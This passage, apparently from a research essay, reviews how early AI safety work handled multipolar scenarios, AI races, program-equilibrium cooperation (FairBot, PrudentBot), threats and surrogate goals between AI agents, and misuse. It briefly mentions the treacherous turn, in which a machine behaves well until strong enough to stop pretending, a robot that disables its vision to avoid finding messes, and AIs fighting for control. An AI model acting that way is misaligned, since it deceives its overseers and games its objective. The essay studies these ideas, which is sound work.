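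Later in the chapter, Bostrom asked how competition would affect digital minds. Those that spent nothing on play or leisure might outcompete those that did. Digital minds might also hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized software, until the economy was highly advanced but no conscious beings were left to enjoy it. He then considered how a singleton might still form. A second leap in technology, such as the move from emulated human brains to fully artificial minds, could give one group a decisive lead. Large groups of copies with the same goals could grow without the infighting that limits companies today. Competing powers could also merge their authority by treaty.

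In the edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with an afterword, Chapter 11, on multipolar scenarios, takes up 32 of the 320 pages of main text, about twice as many as the 15 on decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom also discussed collective superintelligence, a system of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing cognitive system, which is close to what Tomašev and colleagues described in 2025. In six pages on institution design, he considered controlling an AI system made of many agents by having some of them check others. He gave another eleven pages to races and collaboration between projects. But the four chapters on controlling a superintelligence and choosing its goals take up 93 pages, and they mostly concern a single machine.

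Those four chapters, along with the ones on a superintelligence's motives and why it might turn on its makers, had the most influence on technical research. One sign is that researchers still talk about the treacherous turn, in which a machine behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop pretending, and instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to require the same means. They took mainly a term from chapter 11, "multipolar scenarios". LessWrong's wiki entry *Multipolar Scenarios* defines it and credits Bostrom's book.

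Grace noted that Bostrom gave little space to multipolar outcomes, and said this probably did not reflect a broader consensus that a singleton was more likely or more important. She named Hanson as perhaps the loudest advocate of the opposite view.

### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Hanson had worked on the economics of machine labour for years. His early growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* includes both effects that Cowen and Grace later discussed. At first computers do only the few jobs where they have the strongest advantage, and wages rise because computers make the remaining human work more productive. Eventually computers do most jobs, and then wages can fall as fast as computer prices.

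In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson described one multipolar future in great detail. He assumed that engineers would learn to scan human brains and run them on computers before anyone could build comparable AI from scratch. They could then copy the resulting minds, or "ems", cheaply. Most ems would descend from a small number of exceptionally productive people. The ems would work hard for wages close to the cost of running them, in an economy that might double in size every month or so. Many of the displaced biological humans could still live comfortably on their investments.

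Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky about whether one project could leap ahead of the rest of the world, is the clearest counterexample to the claim that multipolar futures were generally neglected. He thought hard about worlds with many digital minds, but his work gave technical safety researchers little to do. Ems, which are emulations of human brains, have human motives from the start, so nobody has to work out how to give them acceptable goals, and his book is much less informative about AI systems with unfamiliar goals. Hanson was also analysing a competitive economy more than proposing a way to prevent one.

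### Moloch and the ascended economy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, brought the subject to many more readers with *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which used an ancient god of child sacrifice as a symbol for what he called multipolar traps. In such a trap, people compete for one thing, and anyone can get ahead by sacrificing something else of value. The others then have to make the same sacrifice or lose, and everyone ends up in the same relative position as before, but worse off.

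One of his examples works like the overfishing game, but with 1,000 players instead of two. Each fish farm on a lake would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm uses one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste. Without outside enforcement, they all stop filtering and nobody earns anything.

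Alexander had been reading *Superintelligence* that month, and his answer to the traps was much like Bostrom's. He acknowledged that a single authority with total control could turn out to be a Stalin, but he put his hope in what he called a Gardener, a power that optimizes for human values and is strong enough to stop the competition. He thought a superintelligent machine could fill that role. So the best-known essay on multipolar traps in this community ends with a reason to align one very powerful AI.

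On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected that competition deserves the credit for everything that has gone right for life and humanity. He pointed out that it has governed life on Earth for four billion years, and said he could fear an "AI god" as easily as Alexander feared competition. Anyone who accepted Hanson's view would see less need for a Gardener or for research on preventing multipolar traps.

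In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander described something very close to the production web. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software. An automated fund buys its shares. Its batteries now power trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies, instead of cars that parents drive to football practice. If this happened everywhere, the economy could grow enormously without serving anybody.

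Alexander himself raised the objection that companies exist because somebody wants what they sell, or because they sell to a company whose customers do, so the chain should always lead back to people. He saw two ways this chain could break. A steel company that wants only mining robots and a robot company that wants only steel could, by accident, trade with each other forever. Or a hundred layers of companies might separate a mine from any human customer, with each layer slightly misreading what the next one wants. If each layer preserved 99% of the customer's purpose, only about 37% would be left at the end. He mentioned a real accident of this kind, in which two pricing programs on a bookselling site drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. One program kept its price just under its rival's, and the other set its own at about 1.27 times the first program's price, so both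 prices rose with every round.

He thought that regulating such companies would come down to the problem of aligning AI. A company programmed to make money within the rules would look for loopholes, and software without offices or executives would be hard to shut down. He also mentioned the more hopeful possibility that the companies would set up a rule of law among themselves to protect growth, but he did not want to guess whether it would protect people.

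Alexander did not expect any of this to happen, because he thought a superintelligence would "explode while still in the lab", before anybody could build an economy around it. His expectation of a fast takeoff shows how somebody could describe a structural risk vividly and still see little reason to work on it.

### A race that ends with one AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the most mathematical of these early works, modelled several teams competing to build the first true AI. It came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Carl Shulman was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded. A journal published the paper in 2016.

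Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI succeeds with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team maximizes its expected utility, valuing its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

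Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected utility of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking therefore pays only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can be as safe as this limit allows and still win:

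s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9 and the follower's is 0.7, so the lead is 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with just under 0.4. Winning would be worth about 0.4 to the follower and letting the leader win would be worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the follower would overtake. If the leader instead chooses 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, the follower can win only with a safety level below 0.2. It gains nothing by overtaking, because letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The leader therefore wins with a safety level of 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 0.6.

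If enmity falls to 0.2 and everything else stays the same, the limit is 0.2/0.2 = 1, so the leader can take every precaution. The follower could win with a safety level just under 0.8, but the leader's success is already worth 0.8 to the follower. The probability of disaster falls from 0.6 to zero because the teams mind losing less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that do not even know that. They thought total ignorance was less strange than it sounds, because AI developers know their own resources but not how hard the problem is. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

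| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row, but this is not always true. If teams know only their own capability and *μ* is 5, so that differences in skill matter far more than cutting corners, the risk is about 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks then, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more competitors.

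Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams that know nothing about capabilities are never less safe than informed teams, and are often much safer. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. The abstract claims more broadly that danger increases the more teams know, but the table shows that at this level of enmity, teams are safer when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues advised building trust, merging projects, agreeing on common aims, and steering research towards methods where cutting corners gains little. Secrecy might also reduce the danger, but it could make trust harder to build.

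The model cannot forecast the risk of a real race, because nobody can measure enmity between real AI companies on a scale from 0 to 1. But it shows precisely how competition can lead to disaster among teams that all want to avoid one. This is structural risk, and people at the centre of the field analysed it with the mathematics of expected utility six years before Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. So the mathematics did not stop them from thinking about more than one agent. However, all the players are human teams, and the game ends when one of them builds the first AI, so the model leaves out conflict, collusion and bargaining among AI systems.

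### Named, then left alone?

Critch did not claim that these ideas were new. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he credited the race paper and the ascended economy as earlier successes in thinking about group processes. He also included *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book by Yudkowsky, the person most closely associated with the single-maximizer picture. The book examines a structural problem, how societies get stuck in bad arrangements that nobody can change alone, though it is not mainly about AI.

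Early AI safety writers did not overlook these risks, but there is a much better case that they did little technical work on them. Grace suggested seven research projects on the first part of chapter 11, including estimating how likely one superintelligence was compared with many, studying the effects of automation on jobs, and finding policies for permanent unemployment. All seven belong to forecasting, economics or ethics, and none involves designing AI systems that can bargain with each other or avoid conflict. The group's next post, *Superintelligence 18*, again proposed investigating how likely a multipolar outcome was, and suggested following Hanson in working out the consequences of emulation. After Alexander's essay, Stuart Armstrong, the lead author of the race paper, argued in a forum post, *Moloch*, that a small amount of coordination could turn some of the nightmares into much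 better outcomes, and said the Future of Humanity Institute might try to do some research on the idea.

There are signs of a long gap after that. LessWrong displays 15 of the 26 posts under its multipolar tag, and of those 15, only Grace's reading-group post was written before about 2020. This is weak evidence, because volunteers add the tags by hand and may have missed older posts. More than a decade after Alexander's essay, the machine-learning researchers El and Zou took the title of their paper "Moloch's Bargain" from him, as the linguistics blog Language Log noted in *"Moloch's Bargain"?*.

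Defenders can reply that there was little technical work to do before developers had built AI systems that could interact. That is a reasonable excuse for not running experiments on groups of AI agents in 2014, but a weaker one for the lack of theory. Armstrong and colleagues analysed a race in eight pages without using any AI, and somebody could have replaced their human teams with AI systems and asked what happens after the first one exists.

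## Did the early theory groups study more than one agent?

Some of the most mathematical early work in AI safety was about interactions between AI systems. In April 2013, MIRI held a workshop in Berkeley where researchers studied how two AI programs with no previous interaction could trust each other. Six people, including Yudkowsky and Christiano, wrote up the results.

### Players that read each other's code

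In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 2, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns 0. This is the overfishing game with different numbers. A player earns 1 more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

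In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program game, in which each player submits a program to play for them and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one. One such pair is two copies of a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), the paper from the Berkeley workshop, calls this program CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 1. The players can therefore cooperate in a game they play only once, without a contract, court or reputation.

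But two copies of CliqueBot defect against each other if someone adds a comment to one or rewrites it in another programming language. Barasz and colleagues compared a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A program could instead run its opponent's code to predict its move, but if the opponent does the same, neither program finishes.

### Cooperation by proof

FairBot, the paper's central program, cooperates if it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Mathematicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so these axioms also allow reasoning about what programs do.

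When FairBot plays against DefectBot, which always defects, it searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates. No such proof exists unless the axioms prove falsehoods, so FairBot defects too. For the same reason, FairBot never cooperates with any program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is harder to see. Each seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself, so it looks as if both will fail to find one and defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reported asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

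Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. He showed that if a system of axioms can prove the statement "if *p* is provable, then *p* is true", it can also prove *p* itself. Let *p* be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code makes it cooperate whenever it finds a proof of *p*, so one can prove from the code that if *p* is provable, then *p* is true. By Löb's theorem there is a proof of *p*, and both FairBots find it and cooperate.

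The theorem can seem like a trick, but its proof is short:

1. Write a sentence *S* that means "if *S* is provable, then *p*". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose *S* is provable. Then the system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *p*". It can also check the proof of *S*, and so prove that *S* is provable. Together these give a proof of *p*.
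3. By assumption, *p* is true if it is provable. So if *S* is provable, then *p*.
4. That is exactly what *S* says, so the system has just proved *S*. Therefore *p*.

Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to online discussions about decision theory, gave the first proof that two FairBots cooperate, in an unpublished draft. Let *A* be the statement that the first program cooperates, and *B* the statement that the second does. The first program cooperates if *B* is provable and the second if *A* is provable, so if "*A* and *B*" is provable, both cooperate. Löb's theorem then implies that "*A* and *B*" is provable, so both do cooperate. The proof doesn't require identical code, so two people could write FairBots in different languages, without consulting each other, and the programs would still cooperate.

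### PrudentBot's extra check

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could score 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues thought this was a serious flaw. They pointed out, half in jest, that a person with a cold is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into a form that would put its host in hospital, but nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

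PrudentBot therefore requires two proofs before it cooperates. It must prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the extra check because it cooperates with everyone. FairBot passes. This table shows what the program in each row earns against the program in each column:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
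|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot runs the extra check in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because that requires showing that Peano arithmetic contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Such a proof would exist if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Without the axiom, PrudentBot could not even cooperate with itself.

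No program does best against every opponent. For example, PrudentBot would do badly against a program that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

### Finite computers and mutual prediction

FairBot, as described so far, searches through proofs of any length, which no real computer could do. Critch's version searches only proofs of up to *k* characters. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that two copies still cooperate if *k* is large enough. He then extended the result to two different programs, each of which cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other cooperates. Each program's limit on proof length grows with the length of the other's code, and if both limits are large enough, the programs cooperate.

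Critch's theorem shows that such cooperation is possible for programs that always finish, but it does not provide a fast way to search for proofs. Even with an alphabet of 26 letters, there are more than 10^141 possible texts of 100 characters, so no computer could try them all. A useful program would need a much better search method.

Critch asked what groups of AI systems would do if they could reason about each other's design. He thought intuitions from ordinary game theory might be badly misleading here. He compared his approach to that of Thomas Schelling, who began his work on nuclear deterrence at the RAND Corporation with simple games. Critch's work is a study of multi-agent risk, and MIRI published it three years after the workshop and five years before he described the production web.

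*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) addresses another puzzle about agents that predict each other. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly. If the first chooses heads, the second foresees this and chooses tails, but then the first should have foreseen that and chosen tails as well. No pair of choices is consistent with both players predicting correctly and playing to win. Game theorists usually avoid the problem by letting players randomize and by treating them as special objects outside the world they act in.

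Fallenstein and colleagues imagined a device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", where the program may consult the same device. If the probability is exactly *p*, the device may answer at random. A program could use the device to check whether it will output 1 more than half the time, and then do the opposite. If the device answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so either answer is allowed and the paradox disappears.

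They called such a device a reflective oracle, and proved that one exists as a mathematical object. A program that consults it can choose the action with the highest expected utility, even if its surroundings contain other programs that do the same. The programs' choices always form a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that leads the players to it. In Matching Pennies, the oracle's random answers make each player choose heads half the time.

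Like the model of the race to build AI, this one can contain any number of expected utility maximizers, but they are programs instead of human teams. The theorem leaves out how players settle on one equilibrium when a game has several, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right. The players all share the same oracle, which selects the equilibrium for them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), which builds on this work, concedes that the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify. AI systems from rival companies would need some other way to reach the same equilibrium.

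### Threats and commitments

Another group, the Foundational Research Institute (later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk), came to study many agents because it was worried about suffering. It works on what it calls s-risks, events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. An AI indifferent to people has no particular reason to make them suffer, but one that wants something from a compassionate opponent might threaten to cause suffering, because that is what the opponent most wants to prevent. In the preface to its research agenda, the group wrote that such threats may be among the largest sources of expected future suffering.

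Jesse Clifton wrote the agenda, and the Effective Altruism Foundation, the institute's parent organization, posted it on LessWrong in December 2019. It became the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton asked how such systems, or people who use them, might end up in disastrous conflicts, and what researchers could do beforehand.

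Suppose a criminal gang threatens to wipe a hospital's records unless the hospital pays. If the hospital refuses, wiping the records takes effort and gains the gang nothing. A hospital that knows this can safely refuse, so the threat is not credible. The gang can make it credible by building a reputation for carrying out threats, or by removing its own choice, for example with software that wipes the records automatically unless the money arrives. AI systems might be unusually good at making such credible commitments, because they may be able to inspect each other's code and rewrite their own.

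The hospital can also commit, by making it impossible for its staff to pay. If the hospital and the gang both commit before either learns what the other has done, the records are lost and both are worse off. Clifton called such outcomes cooperation failures, and they can happen between AI systems that serve their owners faithfully. The Center on Long-Term Risk later gave an example with two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If it takes time to verify the other's commitment, both may lock in the demand before they find out the demands are incompatible.

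Clifton proposed that agents make more careful commitments. In an invented example, two agents each want a prize worth 100, and each can commit to carrying out a terrible threat unless the other gives up the prize. If only one commits, it gets the whole prize. If neither does, they share it equally, and if both do, each loses 400. If the agents choose independently and at random, the equilibrium is for each to commit with probability 1/9. Each can then expect about 44, and both commit about once in 81 encounters. An agent could instead commit to carrying out its threat only if the other refuses an even split. If both do this, each gets 50 and nobody carries out a threat.

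The weakness is that many splits beat 44 for both sides. If each agent insists on 54, their demands add up to 108, more than there is to divide, and they are back in conflict. Game theorists have several formulas for a fair bargain, and these do not always give the same split. So the agents need a shared idea of fairness before the careful commitment helps.

The Center on Long-Term Risk described an experiment on this problem in an overview of its later research, *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*. Researchers trained AI agents with a learning algorithm called LOLA. Agents from separate training runs cooperated in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate. They often failed to cooperate in a game where two players want to meet but prefer different events. Rival companies would train their systems separately, so tests in which an AI plays only against copies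 of itself can make it look more cooperative than it would be in practice. The games were very simple, but the experiment used learning systems, whereas MIRI's theorists had used logic.

### Deflecting a threat

Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann, who worked with the group, proposed that an agent could adopt a surrogate goal. The agent would defend something it does not really value as if it did, which would give anyone threatening the agent a reason to target that thing instead of what it does value.

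Suppose that losing its records would cost the hospital 100, and that the gang demands 10. The hospital pays 70% of the time. Otherwise the gang carries out its threat, which costs it 2. The hospital's expected loss is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37, and the gang's expected gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4. Now the hospital's AI starts to treat losing a file of random numbers as if it were as bad as losing the records. Deleting that file costs the gang only 1, and the AI still pays 70% of the time if the gang threatens it. The gang therefore prefers to threaten the file, which raises its expected gain to 6.7. The hospital's expected loss falls to 7, because losing the file does it no harm.

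This works only if the gang believes that the AI will pay to save a worthless file. Otherwise the gang will go back to threatening the records. Surrogate goals don't stop extortion, and may make it slightly more profitable, as in the example. But because they don't hurt the gang, it has no reason to resist them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) contrasts this with a commitment never to give in, which harms the other side. Clifton also noted that an agent with one surrogate goal might adopt another to protect the first, and then repeat the process. Each new goal must be more attractive to threaten than the last, so the agent could end up giving away much more than it intended.

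Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalized the idea in 2022 as safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. A safe one changes how agents bargain so that all of them end up at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The agents therefore don't have to agree on a fair split or estimate how likely a fight is, the two steps that caused problems for careful commitments.

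Later work asked whether each agent would choose such a change for itself. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) returns to program games and describes programs that "renegotiate". Each program keeps its original demand, but if the demands lead to conflict and the other program can renegotiate too, both switch to a less destructive outcome. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AIs that cannot agree on what values to build into a successor, where one would set off a doomsday device. If they renegotiated, they would still fight for control but would not use the device.

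Such a result still involves a fight, and if fights are less harmful, agents might demand more, much as insurance can make people careless. The agenda treats this as an open problem. It also argues that developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, a company might forbid its AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal to protect itself from threats.

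By 2026 researchers had begun to try these ideas on language models. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* is about making such agents respond to threats against a surrogate goal as they would to ordinary threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. Its informal impression is that models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even after a lot of explanation. The group agrees that very capable AIs would probably use safe Pareto improvements without its help, but argues that the stakes are so large that even a small chance of a mistake matters. Some theorists go further and expect superintelligent agents to avoid war altogether, for instance by merging their goals.

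### How much did this amount to?

Few people did this research. MIRI's contributions came from a small, overlapping group, and MIRI's main technical agenda in 2014 was about aligning one system. The Center on Long-Term Risk wrote in its overview that, compared with alignment, very little work had been done on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems that are each aligned with their owners. It also thought people interested in AI safety lacked expertise in multi-agent systems, partly because they focused on single systems or on one AI with its human users. The center was recruiting and had a reason to stress the shortage, but its description supports the critics' claim that this work was scarce.

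Other AI safety researchers knew about this work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, funded Critch's theorem in 2015 and later paid for Oesterheld's part in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025). A workshop at a large AI conference accepted a version of the FairBot paper in 2014, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derived FairBot's equilibrium again.

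Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter summarized Clifton's agenda, and Shah gave his opinion in a comment under the preface. He thought the agenda made sense for people who cared far more about s-risks than about extinction. Otherwise he expected other technical research to do more good, because an AI that doesn't care about people seemed more likely and easier to address with technical work. So at least one influential reader considered multi-agent conflict and gave it low priority for reasons unrelated to utility functions.

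The bigger limitation is that the work focused on how agents should reason and be designed. Barasz and colleagues were mainly interested in decision theory, the study of what it is rational to do. They warned that their results had no direct implications for people, and that applying them even to governments and corporations would not be straightforward. They also left open what happens when three or more players must divide a prize. Clifton's agenda was broader, with questions about how power might be distributed, how humans bargain when they supervise AI, and what history shows about extortion and arms control. Still, most of the later work he and his colleagues described was about the design of agents.

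In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell argued that program equilibrium also applies to human organizations, since one company can read another's bylaws. The comparison is useful but limited, because staff can ignore bylaws. Clifton had noticed the same problem in machines. Two robots might exchange source code and each prove that the other's program will cooperate, but each robot acts by pressing a button, and nothing guarantees that its program controls its finger.

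If the two fishing companies' AI agents were FairBots with access to each other's code, both would hold back and each company would earn 3 instead of 1. The theorems therefore address one kind of multi-agent risk. But the companies face the same kind of game when they decide whether to keep their prices high, and if their FairBots cooperate there, the result is a cartel. The payoff table leaves out the customers, who pay the higher prices. Two terrorists could use the same method to trust each other, so a theorem about cooperation between programs doesn't show whether their owners are misusing them.

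The theorems also take the players and their payoffs as given, so a proof that two programs will cooperate today does not establish who will still be able to submit a program in twenty years. To study the production web or gradual disempowerment, a researcher would have to model wages, ownership, entry into markets and the power of governments, all of which change as the game goes on.

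## Did early AI safety work dismiss misuse?

Early AI safety writers certainly considered misuse. Whether they dismissed it depends on whether dismissal means denying that malicious users matter, ranking them below misaligned machines, or writing about accidents and leaving malice to others. Early writers often ranked misuse below misalignment but almost never denied that it mattered, and the most influential paper of 2016 deliberately left it out.

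### Terrorists and well-meaning researchers

Yudkowsky (2004) argued in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a designer's wishes make no difference until someone solves the technical problem of giving a machine an acceptable goal that stays fixed. For example, a designer who trains an AI to make people smile might get a machine that covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. When people asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI, he answered, "The outcome is exactly the same." He thought well-meaning researchers at universities and companies were far more likely to build one first, and said he would worry about terrorists after he had finished worrying about the researchers.

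This ranking depends on how likely alignment is to succeed. Suppose the first superintelligence does what its builders want with probability *s*, and its builders have terrible aims with probability *m*. If the two are independent, misalignment leads to disaster with probability 1 − *s*, and misuse with probability *s* × *m*. With invented values of 1% for *s* and 5% for *m*, the risk from misalignment is 99% and the risk from misuse is 0.05%. Misuse becomes the greater risk only if *s* is above 1/(1 + *m*), which is about 95% here. Anyone as pessimistic about alignment as Yudkowsky would therefore rank misuse far below misalignment, however much they feared terrorists. But the argument covers only superintelligence, and a weaker AI that does what it is told can still help a criminal.

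Yudkowsky did care who controlled a superintelligence. He thought humanity would lose its future even in the unlikely case that careless builders solved the technical problem but chose the goal badly, for example by making an AI that protects human life but gives no weight to liberty. He proposed that the first superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. The programmers would get no larger vote than anyone else, and nobody would have a reason to fight over who wrote the program. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he repeated that good builders would not give an AI their own favourite ideas, such as libertarianism or socialism.

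Still, Yudkowsky treated arguments about politics as a temptation. "To save the human species you must first ignore a hundred tempting distractions," he wrote, just after the passage on al-Qaeda. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected at the time, in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), that Yudkowsky discounted the politics of the period before superintelligence and recommended ignoring disputes over how AI is designed. That seems a fair reading of the passage on terrorists, but less fair to the whole proposal, since giving everyone an equal vote is itself a political choice. But such a rule restrains only builders who agree to it, and Yudkowsky mainly argued that the others would fail or come second.

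Bostrom gave more attention to human rivalry, and had already listed a small group with superintelligence among the dangers of a divided world. In *Superintelligence* he distinguished between the problem of a project's sponsors controlling its developers and that of the project controlling its machine. He thought ordinary management methods would be enough to control the developers but that controlling the machine would require new techniques, and his chapters on control are mostly about the machine.

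### Dr. Evil and Dr. Amoral

Alexander made the sharpest early statement about misuse in a reply to people who were worried about it. When Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015, they planned to make its work available to everyone. The journalist Steven Levy asked whether this would empower Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good, so many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor. He thought it would be far worse if Dr. Evil had a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else.

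In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Alexander argued that if Dr. Evil were using a superintelligent AI, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because anybody having that much control over the first superintelligence would be more than we have a right to expect. On what he called a more Bostromian view, the race is between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his research, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the machine on, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon that happens.

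This comes close to denying that misuse matters, but Alexander qualified the claim later in the same essay. He thought if takeoff were slow and AI easy to control, there would be many roughly equal AIs, and OpenAI's plan would make sense. If takeoff were fast and control difficult, careless builders would be the main danger. If an AI could quickly outmatch the American military while remaining well-behaved, "then we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil". He said little about a slow takeoff with difficult control, which is roughly the future Christiano described four years later.

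Alexander also doubted that a slow seizure of power could work, because a government would notice and act once someone became a quarter as powerful as it was. He did not consider even a world run by Google comparable to the probable destruction of the human race. His argument about slow takeoffs assumes that the government would stop Dr. Evil, so it does not apply if Dr. Evil runs the government.

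### A paper about accidents

By 2016, machine-learning researchers at large laboratories had begun to write about safety, and they had a different reason for setting misuse aside. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wanted problems that people could study with existing systems, so they limited the paper to accidents that result from poor design. Their running example was an office cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to work faster, switch off its vision to avoid finding messes, or put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

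"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design process goes wrong. The designer may choose the wrong objective, be unable to check the right one often enough, or train the system on poor data. The scheme has no category for a designer who wants to cause harm.

In their introduction, Amodei and colleagues said they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy" before limiting the paper to accidents, another class of problem. Near the end they listed "abuse" among related topics and asked how to prevent people from using machine learning to attack or harm others. In a footnote they distinguished abuse from security, with a criminal fooling a face recognition system as an example of a security problem and a criminal training a system to break into websites as an example of abuse. They called research on all the related topics urgent and very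 promising.

The entries for fairness and security have six references each, while the entry for abuse has one, an open letter on autonomous weapons. This suggests that machine-learning researchers had little to cite on misuse, but the evidence is weak because the list was meant to be brief.

Amodei and colleagues left misuse out of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but that is not dismissing it, especially since they named it and urged others to study it. But the paper's title referred to AI safety in general, and they noted that public discussions often used "AI safety" to mean reducing the risk of accidents. A newcomer who took their five problems as a complete list of the field's concerns would have concluded that misuse was not one of them. A later critique, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), found a real case fitting the definition of each of three of the five problems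 and looked for what the framework had failed to address.

Amodei and colleagues left out misuse even though they deliberately avoided extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents, which they thought led to needless speculation. The picture of a superintelligent maximizer can therefore hardly be the whole explanation for the omission, although several of the accidents they discuss involve a system that maximizes the wrong thing.

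### The same people turn to misuse

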